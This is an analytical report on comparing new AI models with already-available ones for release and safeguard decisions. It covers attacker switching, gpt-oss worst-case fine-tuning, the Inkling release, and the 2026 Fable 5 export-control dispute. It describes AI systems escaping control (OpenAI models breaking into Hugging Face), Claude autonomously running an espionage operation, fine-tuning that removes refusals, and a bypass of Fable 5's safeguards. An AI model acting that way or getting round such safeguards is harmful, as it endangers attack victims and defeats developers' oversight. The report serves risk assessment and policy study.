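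The evidence has weaknesses. Another AI model, GPT-4, judged whether the code worked, and an AI model also wrote the programming and hacking tasks. All the models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers did not try hard to break the closed models' safeguards, and they accept that a direct attack might have worked better on some tasks.

The experiment also did not quite test the condition that Williams and colleagues describe, in which two models are equally capable and both poorly guarded. An attacker then gains from combining them only if they are good at different things, as models often are. In CAISI's tests, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were almost level on one measure of hacking ability and 22 points apart on another. People have also begun to use several models together outside the laboratory. According to Anthropic, the activist with the stolen keys built a system that checked findings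 from different AI models, though nobody has measured how much this helped.

Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test new models in combination with existing ones and repeat the tests after release. A model that was safe to release in January may become more dangerous in June because another company has released a model that complements it.

### Which models people have chosen to misuse

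In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign, GTG-1002, by a suspected state-sponsored group. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) explain in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that the attackers connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to open-source security software. Claude then carried out long stretches of the operation without waiting for instructions, and the group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The attackers could have downloaded an open-weight model to direct the work, but they chose a closed, monitored one.

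Guru and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. A Russian-speaking criminal group went further, attacking about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Anthropic says the group's stated goal was access to a Claude model that the company had not yet released, but every attempt to reach it failed.

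These choices show that some attackers did not consider public models good enough substitutes. They had reason to think so, since leading open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind closed ones in AISI's tests of cyber ability. But the counterfactual argument concerns an *equally* capable public model. A group that preferred Claude to a weaker open-weight model might still have used an equally capable one.

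People have misused open-weight models when those models were good enough for their purposes. In the study of child sexual abuse material that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed, most of the computer-generated images came from the open Stable Diffusion models. Terrorism cases are spread across more tools. *Guardrails Under Test* cites more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorist groups will rely on both commercial models and open-source tools rather than build their own advanced systems.

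Most of these records show only which model someone chose first. To test the switching assumption, one needs to know what people do after a safeguard stops them, and the public evidence on that is thin. Three of Anthropic's cases from 2026 ended differently:

- In the chikungunya case, the intermediary platform passed rejected prompts to more permissive models. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator came back with new identities and continued to reach AI models through resellers.
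- A researcher planning work on bird flu could not use Anthropic's more capable models because its classifiers prevented it. The researcher carried on for several weeks with weaker Claude models, which Anthropic judged to have given only limited help.
- A propagandist in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and he or she changed the story to rely on anonymous sources.

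Only the chikungunya case clearly involved a switch to other developers' models. The bird flu case is the best evidence that safeguards can reduce the help someone gets even when alternatives exist, though Anthropic could not have seen whether the researcher also used an open-weight model. Neither case clearly shows how an attacker behaves. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the users in the biology cases were working scientists and that Anthropic could not assert that they intended harm.

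Someone whose request is refused can also reword it instead of switching to another model. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, models complied with 17% of requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher. Many people may never need to switch, so a low rate of switching would not prove that safeguards work.

### Why closed services catch more of the misuse

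A company that runs a closed model processes every request and can link requests to an account. It can scan them automatically, have staff investigate patterns over several weeks, and ban the user. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. Anthropic argued that AI providers will increasingly see threats in real-world use that even governments cannot.

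When someone runs an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer does not see how he uses it, and nobody keeps an account record. But companies that host open-weight models for customers could monitor use if they chose to. War on the Rocks (2026) urges these hosting companies to account for the risk of terrorist misuse as best they can.

This difference makes closed models look more popular among attackers than they may be. In the following invented example, 1,000 people misuse AI. Providers detect 20% of the misuse of closed models, while investigators discover only 1% of the misuse of open-weight models.

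| People using closed models | People using open-weight models | Detected cases, closed | Detected cases, open-weight | Closed models' share of detected cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 180 | 1 | 99% |
| 500 | 500 | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| 200 | 800 | 40 | 8 | 83% |

Even when four in five attackers use open-weight models, five in six detected cases involve closed ones. A reader of the records could easily conclude, wrongly, that attackers avoid open-weight models. Anthropic's data are even more one-sided, because a list of accounts banned from Claude can contain only Claude users. The records are good evidence that *some* attackers choose closed models when open ones are available, but they can't show what share do.

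The study of abuse images avoided part of this problem because it started from images people had posted on forums rather than from the accounts used to make them. Investigators can seldom do the same with a cyberattack, and a plan that nobody carries out may leave no trace outside the attacker's computer.

### Accidents and loss of control

The assumption that people would switch to a less safe model also fails for accidents, because someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine wants a correct answer. If a chatbot with good safeguards gives him one, he has no reason to look for another that would give him a dangerous answer. Safeguards against accidents therefore keep their full value even when a careless competitor exists.

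Suppose two chatbots have 10 million users each. With weak safeguards, a chatbot's health advice seriously harms 1 user in 100,000 each year, and with strong safeguards 1 in a million. If one developer uses weak safeguards and the other uses strong ones, 110 people are seriously harmed each year. If the second developer weakens its safeguards to match, the number rises to 200. However, a new chatbot with weak safeguards would add no accidents if it only took users from an equally careless competitor.

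Williams and colleagues include harm to users' mental health and help with suicide attempts among these risks. Suicide is a partial exception to the argument, because a person in crisis might look elsewhere after a refusal, as an attacker would.

Loss of control does not depend on a user's choice at all. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no attacker had picked them for the job, and a second company's less protected model would have made that break-in no less likely. Each poorly controlled system brings its own chance of failure. In Williams and colleagues' example, where a second model with a 1% chance of escaping control doubles the risk, the chance that at least one fails is:

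*1% + 1% − the chance that both fail*

If the failures are independent, both happen 0.01% of the time and the chance of at least one is 1.99%, so "double" is almost exactly right. But two developers may use similar training methods, and their models may share the same flaws. If the second model has a 50% chance of failing whenever the first does, the chance of at least one failure is 1.5%. If the two always fail together, it stays at 1%. In that last case, the second model does not make a failure more likely, but it could make one worse, because two systems would be out of control at once. If one model's escape could set off the other's, the chance that both escape would rise, but the chance that at least one escapes would not.

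A developer can argue that its safeguards against weapons misuse achieve little while a rival has none, but that argument does not excuse weak protection against accidents or loss of control. OpenAI's competitor clause does not distinguish between these risks in advance, so OpenAI would have to do so when applying the clause's condition about overall risk.

### What would show how common switching is

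Better evidence is obtainable, because people who switch leave traces in several places.

| Observation | If switching is common | If switching is rare |
|---|---|---|
| What blocked or banned users do next | They appear on other companies' services or on sites that host open-weight models | They return under new accounts, reword their requests or stop |
| Attempts to misuse closed models after an equally capable open-weight model comes out | Fall | Continue as before |
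| Price of stolen access to closed models after such a release | Falls | Holds steady |
| Computers seized from suspects | Contain open-weight models, used after refusals from closed ones | Contain only conversations with closed models |

AI companies could start by checking how many of the users they ban appear on other companies' services, since Anthropic already shares some findings with other developers and with governments. Logs from the platform in the chikungunya case would be especially useful, because they would show how often it rerouted a prompt to another model and whether that model answered.

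The release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 could help test whether attackers switch to public models. AISI and CAISI both found its cyber abilities comparable to those of Claude Opus 4.6, so attackers who were using Opus 4.6 gained a free alternative of similar average ability. If switching is common, Anthropic should have seen fewer attempts to misuse models of that level in the following months. But AI-assisted crime may be growing overall, which could hide the effect of switching in a simple count. Guru and colleagues rated 33% of the accounts in the first half of their study as medium risk or higher, and 56% in the second half. A better test would compare the trend in cyber misuse with the trend in a field where open-weight models had not caught up.

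Evidence from seized computers will arrive more slowly. *Guardrails Under Test* warns that prosecutions reflect what people did months or years earlier, so cases reaching court in late 2026 may show which models attackers chose when open-weight models were much weaker. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen. Investigators of a real attack could add the most direct evidence by establishing which models the attacker tried, in what order, and which refused.

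## Whether the comparison holds for open-weight releases

If a developer underestimates the risk of a closed model, it can tighten the model's safeguards or withdraw it, but the developer can do neither once it has published the weights. Yet developers of open-weight models are among those who rely most openly on comparing a new model with what is already public. OpenAI in 2025 and the start-up Thinking Machines in 2026 both published accounts of how they made that comparison.

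### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight models since 2019. Less than three weeks earlier, the company had begun treating the closed ChatGPT agent as High in biology. gpt-oss-120b scored below OpenAI's warning levels and refused dangerous requests, but anyone who downloaded it could train it further.

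Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make OpenAI's open-weight model by retraining it. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own methods, they trained the model to stop refusing, then trained separate versions to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI kept these versions private. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while a retrained version beat an approximate expert score of 20%.

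OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports two comparisons. To find out whether an attacker could bring the model up to the High level, OpenAI compared the retrained versions with o3, a closed model that it had already judged to be below High. To find out whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology, it compared them with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

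| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Within the margin of error of all three | Above the approximate expert score (20%) |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
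| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Significantly better than all three | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |
| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 | – |

Wallace and colleagues report that the retrained model did one point better than o3 on the multiple-choice test and worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. The model card has o3 ahead on the multiple-choice test as well, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts o3's lead at 1.2 points. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, while the card mostly used the released one, which may explain the discrepancy. A gap of about a point in either direction is too small to rank the two models.

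In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. The retrained gpt-oss scored 3 points lower than o3 on professional-level security puzzles, and neither model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Retraining achieved little because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks and failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management.

An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated the benefit with this formula for the share of puzzles solved within *k* attempts:

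*1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)*

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and α is 1 if attempts are independent and smaller if the model tends to repeat its mistakes. The model would need an estimated 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would probably expose an attacker on a live network, but not an attacker searching published code for flaws on his own machine. A company running a closed model might notice the attempts, but nobody would be monitoring a downloaded model.

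### How the results affected the decision

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The company also judged the release unlikely to significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. According to Wallace and colleagues, these findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights. OpenAI thus used the comparison with public models as an extra test for a model already below a fixed threshold, rather than to excuse one that had crossed it.

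OpenAI gave the comparison more weight for gpt-oss than in its earlier releases, reasoning that it would have few ways to intervene after release. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, the best open-weight model available at the time, and SecureBio found the retrained gpt-oss generally stronger. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the assessment. After adding them to the comparison, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art, so the apparent added risk shrank even though gpt-oss was no safer than before.

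OpenAI also had to decide how to combine the tests. It pointed out that no single open-weight model was consistently the best. But an attacker can use a different model for each step. By that standard, the baseline is the highest open-weight score on each test, and gpt-oss raised it on unpublished laboratory procedures. That result deserves some weight because the answers were not available online.

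There is good reason to think the study overstated the gap. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models or give them the same tools, so those models could probably have done better. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss without web browsing.

Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. It declined a recommendation to test how well an open-weight model could fill in where a closed one refuses, the kind of combination that Jones and colleagues had tested. OpenAI replied that the test would reveal little because closed models rarely refused its harmless stand-in tasks. That may be true of those tasks, but the decision leaves the added risk from combining models unmeasured.

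### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters, on 15 July 2026. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published on 31 July, the company said that Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small were not among the most capable models. Its release decisions therefore "primarily addressed" whether publishing the weights would add "material incremental risk" beyond what existing open-weight models already posed.

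The company said that finding a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could make a harmful ability easier to use. Wallace and colleagues admitted that their own study left out such factors by treating test scores as the only difference between models.

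Open-weight models can differ greatly in what they can do and what hardware they need. The gpt-oss card notes that a text-only model is of limited use in laboratory work that depends on seeing things. Inkling does not have this limit because it accepts images, as did Kimi K2.6, an earlier open-weight model. But Inkling is harder to run, since even its compressed version needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on a single 80 GB chip and gpt-oss-20b can run with 16 GB. If two models score equally, the one that runs on an ordinary computer gives more people access to the same help.

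Thinking Machines tested its models in three ways:

- **Internal tests** covered weapons and hacking, general misuse, and harmful requests paired with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models.
- **Four outside organisations** tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI looked at weapons and cybersecurity, Scale AI at general misuse, Handshake AI at conversations with vulnerable users, and Apollo Research at loss of control.
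- **A fine-tuning study** tried to bring out the model's worst-case abilities, as OpenAI's had done.

Thinking Machines concluded that its model Inkling was not likely to add material risk. The company's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) supports the claim that Inkling was behind its rivals in general ability. On Terminal Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%. But the card gives no scores for dangerous capabilities, so readers can't tell how close Inkling came to the other models on weapons or hacking, or how big a gap would have been "material".

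It also applies the same conclusion to every area tested, including psychological harm such as emotional dependence on the model. The comparison fits poorly there, as it does for accidents, because people who become dependent on one chatbot would not otherwise have looked for the same harm from another.

### A baseline that cannot fall

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot close an open-weight model again. A moving baseline that includes closed models can therefore fall, while one limited to open-weight models can only stay level or rise.

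| Event | Novice's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Open-weight model A is already public | 3% |
| Closed model B comes out with weak safeguards | 5% |
| Open-weight model C, as capable as B, comes out | 5% |
| B's developer withdraws it | 5% |

On the day of its release, C seems to add nothing. But without C, the chance of success would have fallen back to 3% when B's developer withdrew B. C made a temporary 2-point increase permanent. A developer that publishes weights should therefore exclude from its baseline any model that somebody could still withdraw or protect better. If C's developer had compared C only with A, it would have found the 2-point increase on the day of release.

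OpenAI and Thinking Machines both compared their models with open-weight ones to assess what a release would add. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with o3, but did so to show that gpt-oss was below the High threshold.

When both models are open-weight, the fact that neither release can be undone supports the comparison. If model A is permanently public and model C only equals it, attackers who would have used A gain nothing from C, now or later. But this depends on the developer assessing C correctly. The developer may have missed an ability that appears only after further training, or overlooked how much easier C is to run. The next developer will then count C as part of the baseline, including whatever the first developer missed.

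This is close to the objection from Raman and colleagues at Berkeley. They accept that comparing a new model with other available ones can be useful, but not that it should be the only comparison. They single out open-weight releases because a company can quickly cut off access to a closed model but not to an open one. They argue that making an open release depend on how it compares with earlier open releases would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". OpenAI responded to the same lack of control by giving the comparison more weight.

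The two positions are compatible if the comparison can only count against a release. OpenAI used it that way for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical levels without any single large step, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well. Raman and colleagues' objection is stronger when the comparison is the main reason for releasing a model, as it was for Inkling.

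The baseline can also change quickly. On 16 July, the day after Inkling came out, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Within a day it had replaced Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, The Wire China reported. Any developer that compared its next model with the best open-weight one could now use a much stronger model as the baseline.

Developers can also use open-weight models to help build later models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final phase of training. An assessment of what a release adds would ideally include how it helps later developers, but a comparison of test scores on release day leaves that out.

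How much harm a mistaken release causes depends on what other developers would have done. Suppose 100 novices a month try to make a weapon, and a new model raises their success rate by 1 percentage point, which its developer overlooked. That is one extra success a month. If the model is closed and the developer withdraws it after three months, there are three extra successes, but public weights can't be withdrawn, so the extra successes continue. If another developer would have published an equal model after eight months anyway, only eight of them are due to this release. But if every developer expects a rival to publish soon, each can treat its own contribution as temporary while the total number of successes keeps rising.

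One way to reduce the permanent effect is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start, since an attacker can train refusals away. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls filtering the training data one of the most durable defences available. But OpenAI's gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as the closed o4-mini, despite having about half as much biology-related training data. Thinking Machines describes removing specialised dangerous knowledge as an open research question. For now, a developer can't count on filtering to make up for the loss of its other safeguards.

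### Lighter measures below the frontier

Many open-weight models are clearly weaker than the best closed ones, and heavy testing for all of them would burden small developers for little benefit. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026 by the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, proposes measures that depend on how far a release is from the best closed models.

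| Open-weight model's position | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Above the best closed models | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
| Level with them | Standard tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified tests and self-governance by industry and the open-weight community |

Z.ai has an interest in this arrangement because its own models have mostly trailed the closed leaders. But the framework also calls for stricter treatment of open-weight models, which should count as having crossed a misuse threshold at a lower level of capability than closed ones, because more people can modify them and nobody controls how they are used. It cites Raman and colleagues on the need for a different safety margin. They suggest setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities about halfway to the level of human experts, especially for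 open-weight models.

That margin would have been hard for gpt-oss to meet. Every model OpenAI tested, including the open-weight rivals, beat the 80th-percentile expert on the multiple-choice test of unwritten laboratory knowledge. One such test is not enough to determine whether a model is dangerous, but a developer that applied the halfway mark literally would have had to investigate further before releasing the model.

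The framework's scale is also weak because it compares open-weight models with the best closed model, which keeps improving. Suppose society can tolerate a novice success rate of 4%. The best closed model, without its safeguards, would allow 6%, and an open-weight model 3%. Two years later, the figures are 16% and 8%. The open-weight figure is half the closed one both times, so the open-weight model might qualify for simplified tests both times, even though 8% is twice the tolerable level. If the closed model's safeguards work, they also keep most attackers from reaching its 16%, whereas attackers can get the open-weight model's 8% for the price of running it.

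A model can also be well behind the leading closed models and still be the most capable one that anyone can download. Kimi K3 was in roughly that position in cybersecurity, where the American and British government institutes found it stronger than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading US models. A developer that compared such a model only with the leading closed ones would miss how much its release could help attackers.

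The framework guards against some of this. It sets red lines that do not depend on the closed frontier, warns that small increases can compound over successive releases, and calls on developers to review their thresholds periodically. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about small increases. However, a simplified test may fail to detect that a model has crossed a red line. Raman and colleagues describe a better way to save effort, in which every developer runs cheap benchmarks first and a high score triggers in-depth testing by experts. The amount of testing then depends on the model's own capabilities rather than its rivals'.

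Developers can also choose options between full release and none. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several levels of access that depend on demonstrated safety and context, not on "ideology or precedent". Under that standard, developers could not justify a release by pointing to what others have already published. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely through its own service, and finally as weights, so it could still have stopped during the first two stages.

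### What changes for closed developers

Wallace and colleagues wrote in 2025 that even small open-weight models might reach OpenAI's High level if progress continued at a similar pace. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, may have reached that level in cybersecurity within a year. On the UK AI Security Institute's short tasks, it did about as well as GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model for which OpenAI activated its High cyber safeguards. This suggests that GLM-5.2 reached the High level but doesn't establish it, because OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex was precautionary and GLM-5.2 did worse on a longer simulated attack.

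Once an open-weight model has passed a closed developer's threshold, any later model that only equals it adds nothing under a moving baseline but still crosses the threshold under a fixed one. Under either baseline, the developer needs to know how much harm its safeguards can still prevent. As when a developer withholds a model, this depends on how many blocked novices would switch to the open-weight model. It also depends on how much more capable the closed model is. The table assumes that 1% of novices succeed without AI and 5% succeed with an unprotected open-weight model. It shows how many successes fully effective safeguards would prevent among 1,000 novices.

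| Share who would switch | Closed model that would allow 5% | Closed model that would allow 8% |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 30 |
| Half | 20 | 50 |
| None | 40 | 70 |

A closed developer has the best case for relaxing its safeguards against misuse when its model is about as capable as the open-weight one, and even then only if most attackers would switch to the open-weight model. The case is much weaker when the developer's model is more capable, because its safeguards still limit misuse of capabilities the open-weight model lacks. In both situations, the open-weight model gives the developer no reason to relax its precautions against accidents or loss of control.

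But only defences outside the models, such as faster software repairs or checks by companies that make DNA to order, can bring the success rate of people who do switch below 5%. Wallace and colleagues called for broader investment in such defences, and Thinking Machines plans to give defenders access to capable models in stages. These measures take time to put in place, and a closed developer that is the first to find a dangerous ability in its own model can warn defenders months before an open-weight model is likely to match it.

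## The dispute over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed over whether Claude Fable 5, a closed model, had given its users anything they could not already get from public models. Anthropic had released it with safeguards to hold back its strongest hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of the safeguards, and three days after the launch the government restricted the model. Anthropic replied that other public models could do what the researchers had shown.

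### From launch to suspension and back

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic described Fable 5 as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. According to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its deployment.

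Late in the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the licence requirement the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

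Lutnick loosened the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic give Mythos 5, without a licence, to a list of organisations. The list included major US companies and government agencies (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, therefore came back first, but only for users the government had approved.

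### The government's concern and Amazon's role

iTnews reported that Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The Straits Times carried Bloomberg's account as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

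Most of the explanation came from other people. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Gold reported for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, that the government attributed the discovery to a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon. Gold also reported that the government believed the bypass gave Fable 5 abilities on the level of Mythos.

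Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among the technology leaders who raised concerns with senior officials, according to a single unnamed source in Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown*. Amazon did not confirm this, saying that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. Anthropic later confirmed that the report behind the order came from Amazon researchers. Amazon had conflicting interests because it sells access to Claude through its cloud service and also develops its own models.

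David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Both accounts could be true if Anthropic thought the bypass too minor to justify a fix or a withdrawal, but both come from parties to the dispute.

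### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic set out its case on the evening of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had reviewed a demonstration in which the bypass led Fable 5 to identify a few software flaws. It said the flaws were minor and already known, and that "other publicly-available models", including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It added that defenders use this level of ability every day. Anthropic concluded that the finding did not justify recalling a model that hundreds of millions of people could use, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

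This is the counterfactual argument for a moving baseline, but Anthropic applied it to a failure of safeguards. It asked what the bypass, rather than the model, added to the help already available.

Anthropic gave more detail in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published when the controls ended. The Amazon report also contained one case in which Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic tested other models on both tasks:

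- **Finding the flaws.** Many less capable models could do this, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.
- **Showing how to exploit the single flaw.** Every model that Anthropic tested could do this. It named eight, among them Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

Anthropic argued that users of other models did not have to get around any safeguard to do this work. Some accounts changed that argument. Gold reported Anthropic as saying that other public models had similar workarounds, and Reddie wrote that the bypass affected models that had been on the market for months. Either version would mean that other models' safeguards had the same weakness.

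Two days after the order, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. They know how defenders use such tools, so their support makes it more believable that the work was routine, but it doesn't show what the bypass could reach.

Kimi K2.7 is the most important model on Anthropic's list for the government's stated concern about foreign intelligence services. A US company controls access to GPT-5.5, but no US company can keep Chinese users from a Chinese model like Kimi K2.7. This reasoning resembles the foreign availability test in export law, though none of the reports describes Lutnick as applying that test.

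### Why one demonstration does not settle the larger question

Anthropic claimed that public models could produce the results in the Amazon report, not that they could do everything Fable 5's underlying model could do. Its own description of that model contradicts the broader claim. Fable 5 is Mythos 5 with more safeguards, and Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

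Anthropic argued that those safeguards kept Fable 5 from offering unique offensive abilities. It therefore had to show that the bypass did not give access to the abilities that public models lacked. The demonstrated results could not establish this on their own, as the hypothetical success rates below illustrate.

| | Finding a simple flaw | Carrying out a difficult attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best public model | 95% | 2% |
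| New model with working safeguards | 0% | 0% |
| New model after a narrow bypass | 95% | 0% |
| New model after a broad bypass | 95% | 40% |

If a researcher demonstrates only the simple task, the new model appears to add nothing to the public one, whether the bypass is narrow or broad. On the difficult attack, the new model still adds nothing with the narrow bypass, but it adds 38 percentage points with the broad one.

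The real task seems to have been too easy to distinguish the models, since even Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploitation code. A similar problem had come up in the argument about Mythos Preview that spring.

The government's reported claim has the same weakness. If the Amazon report contained only what Anthropic described, officials had evidence that the safeguards could fail, but no demonstration of Mythos-level abilities. They may have had other evidence they did not disclose.

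A tester could settle the point by using the same bypass on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and public models cannot. Anthropic said the bypass had exposed no such abilities, but it did not publish a test of this kind. It explained that its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless, so someone can get past a classifier and reach only harmless work. Anthropic had made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It put all the bypasses reported so far in this minor category. More serious ones would unlock a specific harmful ability or, in the worst case, a wide range of them.

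Anthropic's best evidence that Fable 5's dangerous abilities remained out of reach came from testing the safeguards, not from comparing the model with public ones. Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and nobody had found a bypass that worked broadly. That makes an easy way to reach the model's full abilities less likely. It does not rule out a narrow bypass that exposes one dangerous ability, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a broad one. Once that happened, Anthropic could no longer answer concerns by pointing to GPT-5.5, because the model underlying Fable 5 can do things that GPT-5.5 cannot.

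### Who made the comparison

Anthropic ran the published comparison on its own product while preparing to sell shares to the public. It did not report success rates, the number of attempts or how much code each model had to search, so readers cannot judge how fair the test was. It also did not name the flaws, so outsiders could not repeat the test from its posts, even though anyone could buy access to several of the models.

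Anthropic, Amazon and the government reviewed the evidence together over two weeks. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the government's testing body, examined Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This assessment, reported by the company that built the safeguards, does not establish whether public models could match what got past them.

No known official document rules on the comparison. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. When he lifted the remaining controls, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*. He said publicly that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". None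 of these passages mentions what other models could do.

### What ended the dispute

Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It accepted that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The company promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also promised to share information about serious bypasses quickly and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists a commitment to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most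 Advanced AI Models*.

This outcome is close to what Sacks had asked for the day after the shutdown, when he hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and Fable 5 would return to general release. Officials did not have to accept or reject Anthropic's argument to reach this outcome.

The value of the fix also depends on the baseline. When the classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had listed among the models that could find the same flaws. If Anthropic's comparison was right, a user may still get the same help, and the new filter does little to reduce the demonstrated risk while inconveniencing honest programmers. The filter is more valuable if the bypass could have led to something that Opus 4.8 cannot do, but nobody has published evidence that it could.

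Anthropic now wants to make the comparison part of a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
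- **Discoverability:** how easily someone else could obtain the technique.

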